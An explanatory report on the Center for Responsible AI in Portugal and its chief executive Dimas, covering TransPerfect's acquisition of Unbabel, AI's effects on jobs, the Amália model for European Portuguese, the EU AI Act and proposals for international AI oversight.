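In August 2025 TransPerfect, a New York translation company, bought all of Unbabel for an undisclosed price. In an interview for ECO News' *US company TransPerfect acquires Unbabel*, Unbabel's chief executive, Vasco Pedro, said the turning point in the decision to sell came at the Web Summit in November 2024, where he presented an internal study of how fast AI translation was improving. He concluded that Unbabel was too small to reach enough customers before the market changed. Unbabel had about 450 employees in 2023, while TransPerfect had around 8,000 and, by Pedro's account, annual revenue of about $1.4 billion.

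Unbabel may also have needed a buyer. Shortly before the sale, the press reported that the investment firm Iberis Capital had learned of "unexpected liabilities" at the company, including tax liabilities. Former employees said the company would not last much longer. Pedro denied that Unbabel had any significant liabilities and said he had been negotiating with three or four possible buyers. He called the sale a success, but it is hard to tell whether investors got a good return without knowing the price.

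Unbabel became a division of TransPerfect, and Pedro agreed to stay for several months. Slator's *TransPerfect buys Unbabel* reported that TransPerfect had "no plans at present" to change the open-source versions of TowerLLM, Unbabel's translation model, or COMET, its program for scoring translations. That was good news for the Center's researchers, whose xCOMET program builds on COMET.

Still, the sale was awkward for the Center. Portugal had funded the consortium to build up its own AI industry, and the member that had received the most public money now belonged to an American company. The consortium also needed a new leader. It still had 21 projects to complete by June 2026, ECO News reported that October. Sword Health took over, an obvious choice as the second-largest recipient of the grant.

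### Where Dimas works now

Dimas had left Unbabel by May 2026, when CMU Portugal (2026) wrote that he "previously served" as the company's vice president of product innovation and listed the Center as his current post. He had probably left by March, when the Lisbon technology community AI.PT advertised a talk by him and described him as founder of Halo NeuroAI and chief executive of the Center, without mentioning Unbabel.

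It is unclear exactly when Dimas left Unbabel. An undated speaker page for Encontro Ciência, a Portuguese science conference, still lists him as an Unbabel vice president, but it also lists Unbabel as the consortium's leader, so it probably predates the handover to Sword Health. He most likely left around the time of the sale or in the months after it. Moving to Halo was already an option, since Farinha was presenting it as an Unbabel spin-off in early 2025.

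Dimas now runs the non-profit association and speaks for the consortium, which Sword Health leads. The PRR project ended on June 30, 2026. Two days later, Dimas told Lusa that the Center was "wrapping up this first cycle", which implies a second, but he didn't say who would fund it.

One possible source is the Portuguese government's national AI plan. According to *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law and tax firm Andersen, the plan includes AI centres for particular sectors in the second half of 2026 and a programme for responsible AI start-ups from 2027. Both would suit the Center, but the plan depends on available funding, with priority for European money.

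### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In a 2024 lecture, Dimas argued that AI can change a job without replacing the person who does it. Researchers call a job "exposed" to AI when AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. But if AI does only some of those tasks, somebody still has to do the rest.

His example was the radiologist. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". *Should I have become a radiologist?*, by the radiologist Ameya Kawthalkar, quotes a longer version of the remark, in which Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

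That deadline passed in 2021, and radiologists are still in short supply. Healthcare in Europe reported Dr Pham's warning of a coming crisis of too many scans and too few radiologists to read them. She knew of only two AI products in clinical use that made decisions without human oversight. One, LumineticsCore, checks for diabetic eye disease, which is not a radiologist's job. The other, Oxipit ChestLink, picks out normal chest X-rays with 99.9% precision and leaves the difficult ones to a doctor.

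Hinton was clearly wrong about the need for radiologists, for one of two possible reasons that have different implications for other jobs. Dimas's reason is that radiologists do much more than read images. They also help choose the right scan, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures such as biopsies. The other is that hospitals and regulators have mostly not let AI read images alone. If that is what has protected radiologists, the protection could weaken as the software improves and regulators approve it.

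The argument is also little help in predicting how many people will have jobs. If AI takes over 40% of the hours in a job, each worker can handle about two thirds more work, so employment holds steady only if demand grows by the same amount. Radiology has a backlog of scans, so demand can probably grow a lot. But a company that answers a fixed number of customer emails would need fewer people, even if AI could not do anyone's whole job.

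How much Priberam's software for coding clinical records affects a job depends on how much of that job is coding. Dimas said the software doubles the speed of the work. If a doctor spends a tenth of the week on coding, that frees only a twentieth of the week, which is useful but doesn't threaten the doctor's job. It would free half the week of a clerk who does nothing but coding, which could put the clerk's job at risk.

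His remark to Business IT that machines are being brought in to replace repetitive cognitive work is best read the same way. It is consistent with the lecture, because replacing a kind of work is different from replacing a whole job. But the distinction makes little difference to people whose jobs consist almost entirely of such work.

### Translators and other workers

Translation, Dimas's own industry, is a harder test of the argument than radiology. At the Web Summit in 2024, Pedro said that human translators might no longer be needed within three years, a period that ends in November 2027. Yadav (2024), in *Unbabel CEO's Shocking Prediction*, noted that Unbabel launched an AI translation service, Widn.AI, at the same time, so Pedro had a commercial reason to make a bold forecast.

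Pedro and Dimas could both be right. Literary translators and court interpreters do many things that are hard to automate, but Unbabel's freelance editors mostly corrected machine output, and less of that work was needed as the machines improved. This had already happened with Unbabel Chat.

The effect reached Unbabel's salaried staff too. When ECO News asked about a restructuring before the sale, Pedro said that AI was making companies more efficient and that price competition forced others to follow, and he described Unbabel's changes as part of this trend. He did not say how many jobs were lost, and a company preparing for a sale has other reasons to cut costs, so his account is only weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

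Pedro has since gone further in the same direction. ECO News' *Vasco Pedro, formerly of Unbabel, launches Spinnable* reported that his new company, which lets businesses "recruit" AI agents, started with 15 "employees", 10 of whom were not human. The count is partly marketing, since there is no standard way to count software as staff. Still, it points to a risk that the task argument misses. A new company may use AI instead of creating jobs, without replacing any existing workers.

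A study coordinated by a professor at Técnico sorted jobs across Portugal by their exposure to automation and to the "transformative" effects of AI, meaning changes in how people work. It put 35.7% of jobs in a "human terrain" with little exposure to either and 12.9% in a "machine land" where automation will do most of the tasks. It split the remaining half or so between "rising" and "collapsing" professions.

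The study supports Dimas's distinction between exposure and replacement, but it also suggests that some regions are more at risk than others. In the northern and central districts of Viana do Castelo, Braga, Aveiro and Viseu, more than 40% of workers are in collapsing professions, while Lisbon and Porto are among the districts with the highest share in rising ones. These are forecasts based on the content of jobs, and Hinton's mistake is a good reason not to read them as a count of future job losses.

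### Amália and the case for a Portuguese model

Dimas has also argued that Portugal needs some AI of its own. In July 2026 he promoted Amália, a language model for European Portuguese, in two interviews on its launch day. He called himself "the person who brings partners together" and, in Lusa's *Amália LLM available for anyone working in AI* (2026), stressed that the Center had not developed the model. The idea came from a workshop on language technology that he and the Center organised and André Martins chaired. Research centres then built the model in 18 months, starting from EuroLLM, an earlier model for the languages of the European Union.

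In Lusa's *Sovereign LLM 'Amália' débuts Wednesday* (2026), he gave three reasons for building it, all to do with sovereignty:

- **Language:** Amália writes the Portuguese of Portugal. Dimas said several start-ups had asked to use it because their customers wanted text that did not sound Brazilian.
- **Culture:** Portugal should keep control of the principles a model follows, or "our morality", as he put it. His example was accurate information about the benefits of vaccines.
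- **Data:** public bodies can run Amália on Portuguese infrastructure, so citizens' data need not go to large American cloud companies.

The language argument is the strongest. Keeping data in the country matters too, but any downloadable model would allow that, wherever it was made. The cultural argument is weaker, because the benefits of vaccines are a matter of medical evidence, not national values. Anyone can also modify Amália, so its makers control only its starting behaviour.

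The model is small, with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Dimas said repeatedly that it was no ChatGPT. He expected people to use it mainly through other services, such as the government's online assistant or a tool that helps teachers plan lessons. A version with 22 billion parameters is planned.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some uses and sets strict rules on data, documentation, human oversight and reliability for "high-risk" systems. The Act matters a great deal to the Center because health was its most important sector and some medical AI counts as high-risk.

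According to its project sheet, one of the Center's official goals was to make Portugal a world leader in responsible AI policy "to influence European regulation" and to attract talent and foreign investment. The Center also wrote a position letter on the AI Act, but it is unclear exactly what changes it asked for.

The practical help available to companies and officials includes a guide called "Beyond the AI Act", which Vieira de Almeida (VdA), the consortium's law firm, produced within the Center. VdA's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes it as covering data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property and contracts as well as the Act. A company selling hospital software has to deal with all of these, so a guide to the Act alone would be of limited use to it.

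BridgeAI, a project funded by Portugal's Foundation for Science and Technology, brings together researchers, companies, public officials and civil society groups to recommend how Portugal should apply the EU's AI Act. Its premise is that the Act leaves many decisions to each country, such as how to supervise companies and help them comply. It is unclear how much Dimas contributed to the project.

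In February 2026 Dimas discussed regulation with Magda Cocco, a partner at VdA, on a podcast from the newspaper Expresso. According to VdA's *The greatest risk we face with artificial intelligence is the potential loss* (2026), Cocco called the Act "extremely complex" and said every company needed to teach its staff about AI. Dimas may not share all of her views.

His clearest statement came on October 16, 2026, when he called for more pragmatic rules that can keep up with the technology, according to Jornal de Negócios' *Criar um organismo internacional para supervisionar a IA será "muito difícil"* (2026). "Pragmatic" could mean fewer obligations or rules that are easier to update. A start-up would probably welcome both, but the second reading fits his wording better.

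The European Commission had already proposed simplifying how the Act applies, and Parliament completed its first reading in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposta de Regulamento do Parlamento Europeu e do Conselho* (2026). Under the original timetable, most of the high-risk rules would start to apply only in August 2026 or August 2027. Hardly anyone had yet worked under them, so the case for changing them rested mainly on what companies expected compliance to cost.

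### An international supervisor

In the same October statement, Dimas said that creating an international body to supervise AI would be "very difficult", mainly because the United States, China and Europe approach the subject differently.

A month earlier, RTP's *OpenAI, Anthropic e DeepMind querem criar entidade para controlar riscos da IA* (2026) had reported that the three developers were working on a body to oversee AI risks. Companies can set up such a body without waiting for governments to agree, which avoids the obstacle Dimas described. But it would have no legal power over a company that refused to join, and none of the three is Chinese.

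In September, Portugal's National Ethics Council went further and called for "world governance" of AI. Maria do Céu Patrão, speaking for the council, said that people with a direct financial interest in AI would claim Europe had too much regulation, according to Observador's *Conselho Nacional de Ética pede "governança mundial" para a Inteligência Artificial* (2026). Dimas has such an interest, as the founder of Halo NeuroAI and the head of an association of AI companies. That is a reason to look closely at his call for pragmatic rules, but it has little bearing on whether he is right that an international agreement would be difficult.

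Arlindo Oliveira, whom Unbabel named to the Center's General Council in 2023, instead emphasized the risks of AI and urged regulation. He said there was no "zero risk" in the safety and control of AI, in RTP's *Investigador português admite riscos conceptuais da IA e apela à regulamentação* (2026).

Speaking in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, a former Portuguese prime minister, asked member states to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the end of 2027, according to Observador's *Guterres quer mecanismo para limitar riscos da IA já no próximo ano* (2026).

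Guterres and Dimas do not directly contradict each other, since something can be both necessary and very difficult. They differ more on what to work on first. Dimas's point about the three powers is a serious objection to a single regulator with one set of rules, but a weaker one to a narrower agreement, such as one on reporting serious accidents, that countries could join while keeping their own laws.

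Rivals have shared a supervisor before. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency when it began in 1957, during the Cold War. But an AI inspectorate would have a much harder job, even if governments agreed to create one, because AI software can be copied in minutes, while the agency's inspectors can count and seal nuclear material.
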